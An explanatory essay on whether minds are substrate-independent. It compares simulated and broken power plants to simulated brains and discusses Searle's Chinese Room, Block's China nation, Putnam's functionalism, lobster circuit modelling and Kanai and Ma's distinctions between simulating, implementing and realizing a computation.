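# Substrate independence of minds and the analogy with broken and simulated machines

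## The dispute in brief: minds, computers and a simulated power plant

Substrate independence is the claim that a mind does not require one particular kind of material, such as living neurons. A substrate is the physical material and mechanism in which a process takes place, such as cells and chemical signals in a brain or transistors and voltages in a computer. Many philosophers and scientists who accept the claim also think that what matters about nerve cells is the computation they carry out by signalling to one another, so a computer running the same computation would have a mind too. Opponents reply that a computer model of a thing is not the thing, and often illustrate this with a more familiar machine.

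The analogy involves three power plants. The first burns gas to boil water, spins a turbine with the steam and sends current to a town. The second has the same boiler, turbine and generator, but its turbine shaft has cracked, so the town gets no power. The third is a computer program of the kind engineers use to train plant operators. It tracks the steam pressure, turbine speed and output, and shows 500 megawatts on the screen when the simulated plant is running normally. It also supplies no power to the town, and the computer running it uses electricity.

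Only the first plant delivers electricity. The broken one is the right kind of machine but is damaged, so it fails for a different reason than the simulated one. A simulation is a process whose states people use to represent the states of another system and to track how they change. Opponents of computer minds base their argument on the simulated plant, which could represent every valve correctly and still supply no electricity to the grid. They argue that a simulated brain could likewise represent every neuron correctly and still produce no mind.

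That reply assumes that a simulated power plant produces no electricity, and that a simulated brain is related to a mind in the same way that a simulated plant is related to electricity. All the disagreement is over the second premise, since nobody disputes the first.

### Programs and hardware

A computation is a change of states according to rules. The power plant contains a simple one in the safety system that shuts off the steam, which has two states, "running" and "tripped". If the system is running and the pressure passes a limit, it changes to tripped and closes the valve. It then stays tripped, whatever the pressure, until an operator resets it. Those rules are the program, and the physical device that follows them is the hardware. Engineers can build the device from electrical relays or from a microchip without changing the rules.

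Ordinary digital computers can follow any set of rules of this kind, given enough storage. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, describes the separation of software from hardware as a core principle of computer science. This separation means that the same procedure gives the same result on different equipment. The plant's generator, by contrast, has to push electric charge down a wire, and no table of rules does that, though its designers have some choice of materials. Roughly, the two sides disagree about whether a mind is more like the safety system's logic or the generator.

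### Which part of the mind is in dispute

The question of whether a machine could have a mind combines several questions. One is about intelligent behavior, which is a matter of what a system can do. Seth adopts Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and considers an ant that learns its way home across a desert a plausible example.

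Understanding is a grasp of what words or thoughts are about. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) describes a man who orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Anyone who understands the story will answer no when asked whether the man ate the hamburger, although this is not stated in the story. By the late 1970s programs could print the right answers to such questions, and some researchers claimed that the programs understood what they had read.

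Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience, such as the pain of a toothache. In the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is "something it is like" to be in a conscious state. Seth gives the example that it probably feels like something to be a bat and probably doesn't feel like anything to be a stone. A system could in principle behave intelligently without feeling anything.

The dispute over simulated brains is mainly about phenomenal consciousness. The power plant comparison has little force when applied to intelligence. Seth, who doubts that present kinds of computer could be conscious, accepts that a sufficiently accurate simulation of intelligent behavior may be intelligent behavior, because intelligence is about doing; computers do play chess, or a version of it. Understanding is a harder case. It was Searle's subject in 1980, but thirty years later he described his conclusion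 as being about consciousness as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* cautions that the original argument does not directly support this change. An argument that settles one question may leave the other open, because someone could hold that running a program creates understanding but no experience, or that a robot might have the experience of a dog but understand no language.

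Whether the right computation is enough for experience also matters for uploads and simulated people. An upload is a computer emulation copied from a particular person's brain. No one has made one of a human being, but Seth traces part of the enthusiasm for conscious machines to the hope of escaping death in this way. A simulated person exists only as part of a computer simulation, whether or not anyone copied them from a brain, and some philosophers have asked whether we are simulated people ourselves. An upload of a dead woman would have its own pains and pleasures if the right computation is enough for experience. Otherwise, it might talk exactly as she did but feel nothing. The abstract of *Energy requirements undermine substrate independence and mind-body functionalism* lists the transfer of minds into computers, the possibility that we live in a simulation, and the moral standing of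 robots among the ideas that people defend by appeal to substrate independence.

### From a hurricane to a power plant

The idea that simulated thinking is not real thinking is older than the weather examples that made it famous. In 1961 Anatoly Mickevich, writing as A. Dneprov, published a story in which 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and act as the parts of a computer. For four hours, each student does simple sums on binary numbers and passes the results to a neighbor. The next day they learn that together they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, the protagonist concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not the thinking process itself.

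*Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain* (Daniel Dennett, 1978) introduces the example of a simulated hurricane, which nobody expects to make them wet. Dennett used it to make a point about method. He thought philosophers had often misunderstood what researchers want from a simulation, since a model need not be indistinguishable from the thing it models. He then proposed to take the skeptic about machine pain seriously by imagining, in more detail than philosophers usually do, how one would write a pain program or design a robot that feels pain.

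Two years later Searle used the same kind of example to argue against the idea that a program could amount to a mind. Near the end of his paper he says he does not know why so many people have believed this. He thinks it should have looked suspicious from the start, because computers simulate many things besides mental operations. Nobody expects a simulated fire to burn down the houses nearby or a simulated rainstorm to soak anyone, so he asks why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. He adds that a computer needs only the right input and output and a program that turns one into the other, whether it is simulating pain, love or rain.

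Searle called the mistake confusing simulation with duplication. Duplicating a system means reproducing its physical makeup as well as its organization, as when someone builds a second power plant from the drawings of the first.

Searle's examples of the fire and the rainstorm come after his main argument, the Chinese Room. In that thought experiment, a man follows a program for answering questions in Chinese but understands none of it. Searle believes this already shows that programs are not enough for understanding, and he uses the later examples to explain how others went wrong. On their own, the examples suggest that minds belong in the same class as fires but do not show it, so a reader who thinks that minds are a matter of computation can reject the comparison.

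A few pages later, Searle gives a reason for the classification. He thinks intentionality, the feature of beliefs and desires that makes them about something, is a biological phenomenon. It is likely to depend on the biochemistry that produces it, as lactation and photosynthesis do, and nobody thinks a computer simulation of those would produce milk or sugar. Since he says only "likely", this is a hypothesis about what sort of thing a mind is, and the milk and sugar examples show what would follow if it were true.

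The simulated power plant is another of these comparisons. It is closer to the lactation example than to the hurricane, because a power plant exists to make a product, and anyone can check whether the product has arrived. Such comparisons are still in use. Seth writes of rainstorms and digestion, and remarks that nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer. In the blog post *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument against the possibility of AI consciousness*, which takes Seth's paper as a recent example, Reichert agrees that the comparison helps to explain what simulations are but denies that it is an argument by itself.

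### What Searle attacked and what he allowed

Searle argued against what he called "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program really is a mind, that it literally understands, and that its program explains how people understand. He did not object to "weak AI", which treats the computer as a powerful tool for stating and testing hypotheses about the mind. "Strong" here does not describe a machine's abilities, so even a computer that outdid every human being at every task would not settle whether strong AI is true. In The New York Review of Books, reviewing a collection edited by Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter, Searle stated the theory more briefly: "minds just are computer programs of certain kinds".

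Searle was responding to modest programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about restaurant stories, but he meant his argument to cover any computer simulation of human mental life, including the one closest to an upload. He imagined a program that simulates the actual sequence of neuron firings in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is following a story. He then imagined a man doing the same job with water pipes, opening and closing valves as a rule book directs, with one connection for each synapse in the speaker's brain. The system produces the correct answers, but Searle could find no understanding in the man or in the pipes, and he thought it absurd to look for it in the two together. He concluded that such a simulation copies the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to produce mental states.

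Searle accepted that a computer could simulate a brain. In a later paper, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he said this follows trivially from the standard thesis that a digital computer can simulate anything we can describe precisely enough as a series of steps. Faster machines and better brain scans would therefore not have changed his mind.

Searle also thinks that machines can obviously think: "We are precisely such machines." He says an artificial machine could think too if its nervous system were sufficiently like ours, since anyone who duplicates the causes can duplicate the effects. Martians might even have minds and brains made of different stuff. He considers whether that is possible an empirical question, like whether something other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. He also grants that a digital computer can think, if the term covers anything that can be described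 as running a program, because brains fit that description. But he denies that anything could think solely by virtue of running the right program.

According to Searle, a thinking machine needs causal powers equivalent to those of a brain. A causal power is an ability to bring something about through physical makeup. A wind farm has no boiler or steam, but it shares the causal power that matters in a gas plant, the ability to deliver current. That power is easy to identify in a power plant, but Searle does not identify the corresponding power of the brain. Margaret Boden, one of the critics surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objected that whatever understanding we have of the brain comes from studying how it handles information, not from unspecified causal powers.

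These concessions narrow the disagreement. Searle does not hold that a mind requires living neurons, so he can accept substrate independence as the opening paragraph defines it. He rejects computational sufficiency, the claim that physically running the right computation is enough for a mind, and the simulated power plant bears on that claim. Dennett's later position combines support for computational sufficiency with doubt about substrate independence in practice. In 1987, he wrote that programming "is precisely what could give something a mind", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But he also thought it "empirically unlikely" that the right sorts of programs would run on anything except organic, human brains.

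## Substrate independence and the argument that computation is enough

Searle allows that Martians might have minds and brains made of different stuff, but he denies that a program could give anything a mind. These positions are compatible because the same kind of thing can be made of different materials without being a computation. Power plants, for example, all supply current to the grid, but they generate it in different ways. Coal and gas plants turn a turbine with steam, and a hydroelectric plant turns one with falling water. A solar panel has no moving parts and generates current when sunlight frees electric charges inside a semiconductor.

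Philosophers call it multiple realization when the same kind of state or function occurs in physically different systems. For example, electricity can be generated without coal, water, or even a turbine, but no computation generates it.

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, in *Information Processing, Computation, and Medium Independence*, uses mousetraps to explain the difference between multiple realizability and medium independence. A spring trap and a glue trap work by different mechanisms, so mousetraps are multiply realizable. But both are mousetraps because they catch mice, which are a particular kind of physical thing. *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization* (Polger and Shapiro, 2023) quotes and criticizes a 2020 book in which he makes the same point about devices that pull corks, which need corks and bottles to work on.

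A medium-independent process is defined only by the relations among its distinguishable states, and any physical quantity that can take enough different values can carry those states. Piccinini's test is whether even the inputs and outputs could be physically different. A power plant fails the test because its output has to be electric current. The logic between the gauge and the valve in the plant's safety system passes, because relays, a microchip, or full and empty water tanks could carry its two states. The safety system as a whole fails, because it has to measure real steam and close a real valve.

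Medium independence implies multiple realization, except in unusual cases such as a process that takes up the whole universe. The reverse does not hold, as the mousetrap shows. Rescorla, in *Gualtiero Piccinini's Physical Computation*, calls medium independence a strong form of multiple realizability and notes that most processes scientists study, such as human digestion, lack it.

Computational sufficiency is the further claim that running the right computation is enough to produce a mind. A person could agree that any suitable material can run a given computation and still deny that a mind comes with it. Examples of minds in different materials would not settle whether computation is enough, because minds might be like electricity, which many kinds of machine can produce but no program can.

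### Four premises

An argument for computational sufficiency has to connect the brain to the computation and the computation to the mind. It needs four premises:

1. A brain's causal organization, the pattern of which parts affect which others and how, fixes its mental states.
2. The organization that matters for mental states is computational.
3. A physical machine of another kind can implement the same computation.
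4. Whatever implements that computation has those mental states.

To implement a computation, a machine needs states and transitions that match the computation's, including for inputs it never receives. A valve that has rusted shut behaves like the valve in a tripped safety system as long as nobody touches it. But it does not implement the safety system's rules, because it would stay shut even if an operator pressed the reset button.

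The claim that whatever implements the computation has the mental states needs its own defense, though it can look like a repetition of the preceding point. Among gas plants of one design, the positions of the valves fix how much power comes out. It does not follow that anything with the same valve positions generates power, because these plants also share gas, boilers and magnets. Similarly, organization might fix the mental states of living brains, which all contain neurons, without giving any mental states to a machine without neurons.

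### Octopus pain and causal organization

Functionalists hold that a mental state is what it is because of its causes and effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a doorstop, which can be wood or rubber as long as it holds the door. Historically, most of the support for this view came from comparisons with other animals, though some comes from thought experiments in which artificial parts gradually replace neurons.

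In the 1950s some philosophers held that sensations are brain processes, just as water is H2O. Hilary Putnam replied in 1967 that mammals, reptiles and mollusks can all be hungry or in pain, although they are unlikely to share a brain state. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, for example, mammals have a cortex and reptiles do not. In the theory Putnam attacked, every kind of mental state was supposed to match some kind of neural state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* points out that a critic therefore needs only one mental state that two species share but their bodies realize differently.

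Putnam proposed that pain is instead "a functional state of a whole organism". He spelled this out with a probabilistic automaton, a machine defined by a table. For every state S and every set of sensory inputs I, the table gives the probability of each next state, P(S′ | S, I), and of each movement, P(O | S, I). The safety system in the power plant is a simple automaton in which every probability is 0 or 1. On Putnam's account, an organism is in pain when it is in a state that such a table relates in certain ways to inputs, movements and other states. For instance, injury makes the state likely, and the state makes crying out and pulling away likely. Nothing in the table requires neurons, and Putnam noted that even an immaterial soul could satisfy it.

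Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, reconstruct how Putnam reasoned from animals to computers. Different hardware can realize the same Turing machine (an idealized computer), and different organisms can realize the same psychological state. If psychological states are also a matter of function, then the best explanation of the parallel is that Turing machines specify those functions. This inference to the best explanation is weaker than the argument against identifying pain with a brain state. Electricity generation is also a matter of function and occurs in many physical forms, but nobody explains this by supposing that power plants are Turing machines. At most, the octopus shows that pain does not require a human brain. Pain could still be like either the logic of the safety system or electric current.

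The octopus example may not show even that much. Jaegwon Kim and David Lewis suggested early on that human pain could be one physical state and octopus pain another, so that pain would still match a single brain state within each species. The forum post *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* raises a difficulty about felt experience in particular. Octopuses avoid things that have hurt them, so their pain plays roughly the role that ours does. But concluding that it also feels the same requires assuming that whatever plays the same role feels the same, which is what the example was supposed to support.

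Evidence from within a single species is also disputed. In 2000 Laurie von Melchner and colleagues reported on ferrets whose optic nerves they had redirected to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The ferrets could see, apparently using their auditory cortex. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, skeptics reply that these ferrets saw much worse than normal ones and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex. On that reading, the auditory cortex took over vision to the extent that it came to resemble visual cortex.

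### Twenty million lobster circuits

A modeling study of a lobster's nervous system gives much more exact evidence that different circuits can do the same job. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied the pyloric rhythm, which a small cluster of neurons generates to drive muscles in the animal's stomach. The neurons fire in bursts in a fixed order, starting with a pacemaker group, followed by a cell called LP and then a group called PY. They asked how precisely the cells and their connections have to be tuned to produce this rhythm.

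The team reduced the circuit to three model neurons joined by seven synapses, the connections through which one neuron affects another. They chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which makes 150 combinations of cells. Each synapse could take one of five strengths, from zero to 100 nanosiemens (a unit of electrical conductance), and the three synapses onto PY could take a sixth. Pairing every combination of cells with every combination of strengths gave 20,250,000 circuits. Simulating and classifying them took several months on a computer cluster.

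About a fifth of the circuits, 4,047,375, produced bursts in the right order with the right gaps. The team then measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of the cycle and of each burst, in recordings from 99 lobsters, and kept only the circuits that fell within two standard deviations of the average on all 15. That left 452,516, or 2.2 percent of all the circuits tested. These included all 150 combinations of cells, and six of the seven synapses still ranged over every strength tested. The seventh, from LP to PY, was almost always weak, as it is in real lobsters. One pair of circuits had nearly identical rhythms even though every conductance the team compared differed by a factor of three or more.

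So similar activity does not require similar components. But nearly 98 percent of the circuits failed the stricter test, and circuits with identical synapses could behave quite differently when their cells differed. The successful circuits share a workable balance among their settings. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* describes later work that used a modified version of the model and started from 100 sets of parameters with similar output. The rhythm tolerated changes to the synapses better than changes to the cells' own currents.

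None of this shows that silicon could do what neurons do. All 20 million circuits had the same types of cell and the same wiring plan, and the same eight currents flowed through the cell membranes by the same rules. Only the amounts differed. Piccinini's chapter *Mechanisms, Multiple Realizability, and Medium Independence* distinguishes multiple realizability proper, which requires different mechanisms, from "variable realizability", which requires only some difference in the underlying properties and occurs everywhere. Two gas plants with boilers of different sizes are an example of variable realizability, and the lobster circuits appear to be too.

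The study also compared patterns of firing, not minds. An electronic device that drove a lobster's stomach muscles with the right timing would show that silicon can produce the pyloric rhythm. Whether silicon could also produce pain would depend on whether pain, like the rhythm, is a matter of timing and sequence.

### Whether the relevant organization is computational

The best reason to think so comes from the way neurons signal. A neuron either fires an impulse or does not, and a stronger stimulus typically makes it fire more often. Edgar Adrian, who discovered these properties, described nerves as transmitting information as early as 1928. Piccinini and Andrea Scarantino argue that the brain's processing depends mainly on the rate of the impulses, whatever their other physical properties. Light, sound and pressure all reach the brain as impulses of the same general sort, so the brain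 apparently does not need a different medium for each. Computational models also describe vision, memory, attention and decision-making well.

A good computational description does not by itself make the thing described a computer. Polger and Shapiro observe that one could describe digestion as a function from undigested food to digested food, and that this would be a poor reason to regard stomachs as computers. They draw on the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who thinks many computational models in neuroscience explain why it is useful for a group of neurons to respond as it does. A model can do that without describing the mechanism that produces the response.

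Chirimuuta (2024), in *The case against medium independence*, goes further and holds that most signaling in the brain, including the firing of impulses, is medium-dependent. Brains had to evolve to work efficiently with living cells, and on her account they did so by exploiting the particular properties of those cells. The forum post on *Computational functionalism* adds that computers keep software separate from hardware so that people can load new programs, which brains never had to do. It also questions whether the mind's program could be found at any level of description between biophysics and behavior. The details of how chemical messengers move and how cells get energy seem to affect both firing and the mind.

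Piccinini answers that every implementation of a computation depends on its medium. A microchip works because of the specific properties of silicon, yet other devices could run the same program. This is a fair reply to the argument from evolution, because a process can exploit its material and still carry out steps that another material could carry out differently. But it does not show that those steps include everything a mind needs. Piccinini believes that neural processes involve computation, but also that some aspects of consciousness are not computational. A reader could therefore accept his whole account of the brain as a computing system and still reject the premise where it concerns felt pain.

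### What Turing universality proves

Different makes of computer can carry out the same computation, as they do when they run the same word processor. Alan Turing gave a general reason for this in 1936. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules. A universal Turing machine can do the work of any other Turing machine once it has that machine's table on its tape. Any physical system that can act as a universal machine, even a person moving pebbles by hand, can therefore compute whatever any digital computer can, within the limits of its storage.

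This result shows that computation is substrate-independent. Extending it to minds, as is sometimes done, requires the extra assumption that the right computation is enough for a mind, which is the point in dispute. If the proof worked without that assumption, it would also show that power plants are substrate-independent, since a universal machine can calculate the output of any generator. Nick Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a simulation, for example, has to assume separately that minds are substrate-independent.

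The result also concerns only what a machine computes, not how. When a reader suggested that medium independence was just Turing's idea of a machine that can simulate any other, Piccinini called universal machines "an entirely separate notion". A machine that simulates another computes the same function, but usually has a different architecture and goes through a different process. A Dell computer can simulate an Apple without becoming one. The reader disagreed, and said that a Dell running the simulation is a realization of the Apple. If mental states depend on the steps by which a brain gets from input to output, a defender of the premise has to show that the other machine can reproduce the relevant steps, not only the outputs.

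Polger and Shapiro question whether even that much follows from the idea of computation. They distinguish two meanings of "abstract". Numbers and Turing machines are abstract because they are mathematical objects, which is why a Turing machine can have an endless tape. A description is abstract when it leaves out detail. Brains are physical, so only the second meaning applies to them, and leaving detail out of a description does not change the thing described. For example, calling water "the stuff that fills the oceans" does not make it multiply realizable.

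They turn this into a dilemma for Piccinini. Sometimes he defines medium independence in terms of multiple realizability, and then anyone who argues that minds are multiply realizable because they are computational has assumed the conclusion. At other times he means that a process responds only to some physical properties of the things it works on, such as the differences between stretches of an impulse train. But most causal processes ignore some properties of the things involved, and the differences that matter are still physical, so another material might not be able to supply them. Maley, in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, also rejects Piccinini's account because of the role medium independence plays in it.

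The dilemma works against anyone whose only reason for thinking that silicon could do what brains do is that brains compute. It is weaker when someone can write the computation down. The complete table for the safety system takes only a few lines, and working devices made of different materials follow it. No one has written down the table for a human mind, so there the premise is a prediction. Objections based on energy concern the practical question of whether other materials could run the computation with a reasonable amount of energy.

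### The room and the nation

Suppose someone wrote down the computation that a person's brain carries out, and a machine followed it in every detail. The machine would react to injury as a person does, remember it and complain about it afterwards. The best argument that the machine would feel pain is that the computation would already account for everything the pain causes, leaving nothing for living tissue to add. With the Chinese Room, Searle tried to describe something that runs the right program but lacks the mental state.

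Searle imagines following the program himself, locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions in English. When people pass in questions in Chinese, he looks up the symbols by their shapes and hands back other symbols, which are good answers. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of the argument, if strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything running it understands Chinese. But Searle could run that program without understanding Chinese, so strong AI is false.

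According to the systems reply, the system as a whole understands Chinese, even if Searle does not. He is only one part of it, comparable to the processor in a computer, and the system also includes the instructions, the symbols and the scratch paper. Searle replied that he could memorize the instructions and do all the work in his head while walking around outdoors. He would then be the entire system, and he still would not understand Chinese.

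He might not be the entire system. David Cole and Ned Block argue that a man who had memorized the program would be more like a case of multiple personality, with an English speaker and a Chinese speaker in one head. Cole argues that if someone asked Searle in Chinese how tall he is, what he had for breakfast and what he thinks of Mao, the answers would express the memories and opinions of somebody else, or of nobody. Jack Copeland points out that parts of our brains solve difficult equations whenever we catch a ball, though we could not solve them ourselves. A man may therefore misjudge what is going on inside his own head.

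These replies expose a gap in Searle's argument. He has good grounds for saying that he would not understand Chinese, but he needs the stronger claim that nothing in the situation would. The replies do not establish that anything would, however, and Michael Shaffer thinks that the familiar versions of the systems reply assume what they need to prove. There is no agreed way to measure understanding, as there is for electricity. If Searle worked through the program for a simulated power plant by hand, nobody would suggest that he, the book and the paper were together generating electricity, because a meter would show that they were not.

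A functionalist can also object that one man does everything in turn in the Chinese Room, so very little of a brain's causal organization survives. Block's thought experiment in "Troubles with Functionalism" (1978) avoids this objection. He imagines that everyone in China has a telephone and a list of numbers. Some people start by calling everyone on their lists, and anyone whose phone rings then calls everyone on their own list. Nobody has to say anything. The lists make the pattern of calls match the pattern of firing among the neurons of someone in pain.

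If causal organization fixes mental states in any material, the nation is in pain, even if no citizen is. Block doubted that this was plausible. His example therefore counts against the premise that whatever implements the computation has the mental states, and also against the premise about causal organization, if that premise is meant to cover more than living brains. Block was also among the first to press the systems reply against Searle. The two positions are consistent because the nation example was mainly about felt experience, while Searle's room is about understanding, and a system might have one without the other.

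Cole answered with the reverse thought experiment, in which each of his own neurons was conscious and knew what it was doing as it received chemicals from its neighbors and squirted more at others. Such neurons would wrongly find it absurd that all this activity added up to a person who understood English. The nation is also harder to picture than it seems. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and China has about 1.4 billion people, so each citizen would have to play the part of about sixty neurons, some of which fire many times a second. Anyone who judges that such a system could not be in pain is probably imagining a much smaller and simpler telephone network.

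Gottfried Leibniz used a similar thought experiment in the *Monadology*. He imagined a thinking machine enlarged until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor, he said, would see only parts pushing on one another and nothing to explain a perception. A visitor to an enlarged brain would not find an explanation either. We cannot see how neurons add up to pain, so our failure to see how telephone calls could do so is only weak evidence that they do not. The skeptic can still reply that each of us knows from experience that a being with a brain can feel pain, but has no such evidence about telephone networks.

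## Simulating a system, running its computation and copying it

Searle contrasted simulation with duplication, but a machine could also carry out a brain's computation without copying its material. The citizens in Block's example would do this by signaling to one another, and the pattern of their signals would match the firing of the neurons whether or not anyone used it to study a brain. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, define these three relations separately to ask which of them a mind requires.

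They use the familiar definition of simulation, in which an observer takes a machine's states to represent those of a target. Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, adds that the simulator's behavior must match the observer's model of the target, once the observer has translated one into the other. Under this definition, a language model that answers "heads" 51 percent of the time is an approximate simulation of a fair coin for anyone who tolerates an error of one percentage point.

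Implementation, which the rusted valve failed to achieve, requires a machine's states and transitions to match a computation's even for inputs that never occur. But it allows the match to come from an observer, who could devise a code that pairs the states of some complicated object with those of a computation. Triviality arguments rely on this possibility. Kanai and Ma rule it out with a stricter relation, intrinsic realization, which also requires the states to be the machine's own. Each state must affect how the machine behaves and responds to disturbance. A companion paper, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026), gives the example of a transistor. Engineers choose whether to call a high voltage 1 or 0, but their choice has no effect on whether the voltage switches the next transistor. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) argues that no symbolic computation could meet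 this condition, because dividing continuous physical changes into symbols always takes an observer.

Duplication, in Searle's sense, also requires the same physical makeup. To instantiate something is to be a real case of it. A machine has to deliver electricity to be a real case of a power plant, for example. Kanai and Ma do not define instantiation separately, but a system that realizes a computation intrinsically is a real case of that computation. The two sides disagree about what it takes to be a real case of a mind.

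### Which relations entail which

A duplicate of a machine realizes every computation the original realizes, and anything that realizes a computation also implements it. The converses are false. Relays and a microchip can both realize the safety system's rules without being duplicates of each other, and an object that matches a computation only through an observer's code may implement it without realizing it. A duplicate of a working power plant is also a real power plant, but two real power plants need not be duplicates, as with a gas plant and a hydroelectric plant.

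Kanai and Ma call implementation stronger than simulation because it requires more of the machine than an observer's interpretation. However, a machine can implement rules without simulating anything. The relays in the safety system implement its rules but represent no other machine, unless an instructor uses them to explain one. Simulation also does not require implementing the target's rules. A film of the control room can represent everything the gauges did one afternoon, but it does not follow the rules that connect them. The program that trains plant operators both simulates and implements, because it follows rules that engineers wrote to describe the plant, and people use the results to represent the plant.

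### 500 megawatts on a 10-kilowatt computer

Suppose this program calculates the plant's output in megawatts by multiplying the steam flow, in kilograms per second, by 1.25. When the flow is 400, the program sets the output variable to 500 megawatts. The computer running it draws 10 kilowatts, turns nearly all of that into heat, and delivers no power to the grid.

The computer physically contains transistors, voltages, the current that warms the room, and a group of memory cells holding the pattern 111110100, which is 500 in binary. The steam, the turbine and the 500 megawatts are only represented. The same pattern could stand for 500 kilowatts or 500 sheep, and relabeling it would change nothing in the machine.

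The link between the two numbers is also physical. If a trainee halves the steam flow to 200, electrical changes in one part of the computer cause the output cells to change to the pattern for 250. The computer actually multiplies, so it implements the model's rules, but it moves no steam and is not a power plant. A duplicate of the plant, built from the original drawings, would burn gas and deliver 500 megawatts.

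Calling the machine a simulation does not help decide whether a mind is more like the multiplication or the steam, because the word describes only how people use the machine, which may also be something else.

### A machine with two variables

Two machines can have the same outputs and differ in how they produce them. Kanai and Ma show this with a very small system that has two internal variables, x and y, and an input, u. Each is always 0 or 1. At every step the variables change together according to two rules:

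x′ = y

y′ = x XOR u

The marks stand for the new values. XOR, or "exclusive or", gives 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they are the same. The output is simply x. If both variables start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0, the system runs like this:

| Moment | x (output) | y | Input u | New x | New y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
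| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | none | | |

At moment 1, x is 0 and the input is 1, so y becomes 1. That 1 moves to x a step later and appears as the output at moment 3. In general, the output two moments from now is the current output, flipped if the current input is 1. The whole run outputs 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1.

Kanai and Ma compare four devices that can produce this sequence. A recurrent machine has one register (a small physical memory) for x and one for y, and it overwrites both at every step. An unfolded circuit has a separate part for each variable at each moment and no loop, so the signal passes through each part once. It gives the right outputs for any inputs, up to the number of steps its designer allowed for. A lookup table stores the correct output for every possible history of inputs, which takes 63 entries for a run of this length and more than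 two million for a run with twenty inputs. A playback device stores only the six outputs of the recorded run.

The devices produce the same outputs when given the original inputs. An experimenter can tell them apart either by changing the second input from 0 to 1 or by leaving the inputs alone and holding y at 1 from moment 3 onward.

| Device | Original inputs | Second input changed to 1 | y held at 1 from moment 3 |
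|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent machine | 001001 | 001100 | 001111, by holding one register |
| Unfolded circuit | 001001 | 001100 | 001111, by holding three separate parts |
| Lookup table | 001001 | 001100 | Has no part that acts as y |
| Playback | 001001 | 001001 | Has no part that acts as y |

The playback device fails the test of changing an input, because it repeats its recording regardless. The lookup table passes that test but fails when the experimenter changes its internal parts. Someone could label a few of its storage cells "y", but changing them would not alter the later outputs as the rules require. Kanai and Ma allow that an engineer could build a table whose parts did respond correctly, but they would then count it as a mechanism that realizes the system rather than a mere table.

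The unfolded circuit is harder to classify. It can give the same outputs as the recurrent machine even when the experimenter interferes with y, but only if the experimenter holds the parts for y at moments 3, 4 and 5 separately, since no single part acts as y throughout. On Kanai and Ma's account, this is a difference in organization, because one intervention on the recurrent machine has no single counterpart in the circuit.

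The example does not show that the difference matters to a mind. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a survey of the levels at which one can describe a system, uses the term "shallow functionalism" for the view that mental states depend only on behavior. On that view, the table would have the same mental states as the recurrent machine. Theories that tie consciousness to feedback would imply that neither the table nor the unfolded circuit is conscious, and critics have used unfolded circuits to argue against those theories. A defender of the circuit could fairly ask why it should matter whether one part does the same job three times or three parts do it once each, and Kanai and Ma leave that question open.

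Ma and Kanai's second example is a Hopfield network, where internal organization makes a more visible difference. The network's nodes influence one another until they settle into one of several stored patterns. After a slight disturbance to a node, the network restores the pattern, but a larger disturbance can send it to a different one. A table of the network's answers would not correct itself in this way. Ma and Kanai also doubt that a standard chatbot has a lasting organization of this kind. Its internal activity is temporary, and the text of the conversation and the model's fixed settings are most of what persists.

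### Why a film of a brain is not a running brain

A film of a brain resembles the playback device. However detailed the film is, one frame does not cause the next, and the person in it would give the same reply to a different question. Kanai and Ma exclude films for this reason. They also exclude a file that lists every connection in a brain, because a file stored on a disk does not go through the brain's changes.

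A film also lacks living cells, which might seem to be the real problem. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, avoid this complication by imagining a recording that plays in the brain. Researchers record every impulse in every neuron while a woman sees a green light and presses a button to report it. They then use electrodes to force each neuron to repeat its recorded firing with the same timing, and she presses the button again. But the neurons no longer make one another fire, because the electrodes override whatever each neuron receives from the others.

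Blocking every connection between the neurons would therefore leave the firing unchanged. So would cutting the brain apart and moving the pieces away from one another, as long as the electrodes kept working. If the firing alone produced the experience of green, the scattered neurons would have that experience too. Computational functionalists can avoid this conclusion by saying that the experience stops when the replay begins, since the neurons are no longer carrying out the computation. They must then accept that a brain can fire in exactly the same way on two occasions and have an experience on only one of them.

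The philosopher Colin Klein argues that whether a system computes depends partly on what it would have done with other inputs, while whether someone is in pain presumably depends only on what is actually happening. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) takes up this general difficulty as an objection to the idea that computers could be conscious.

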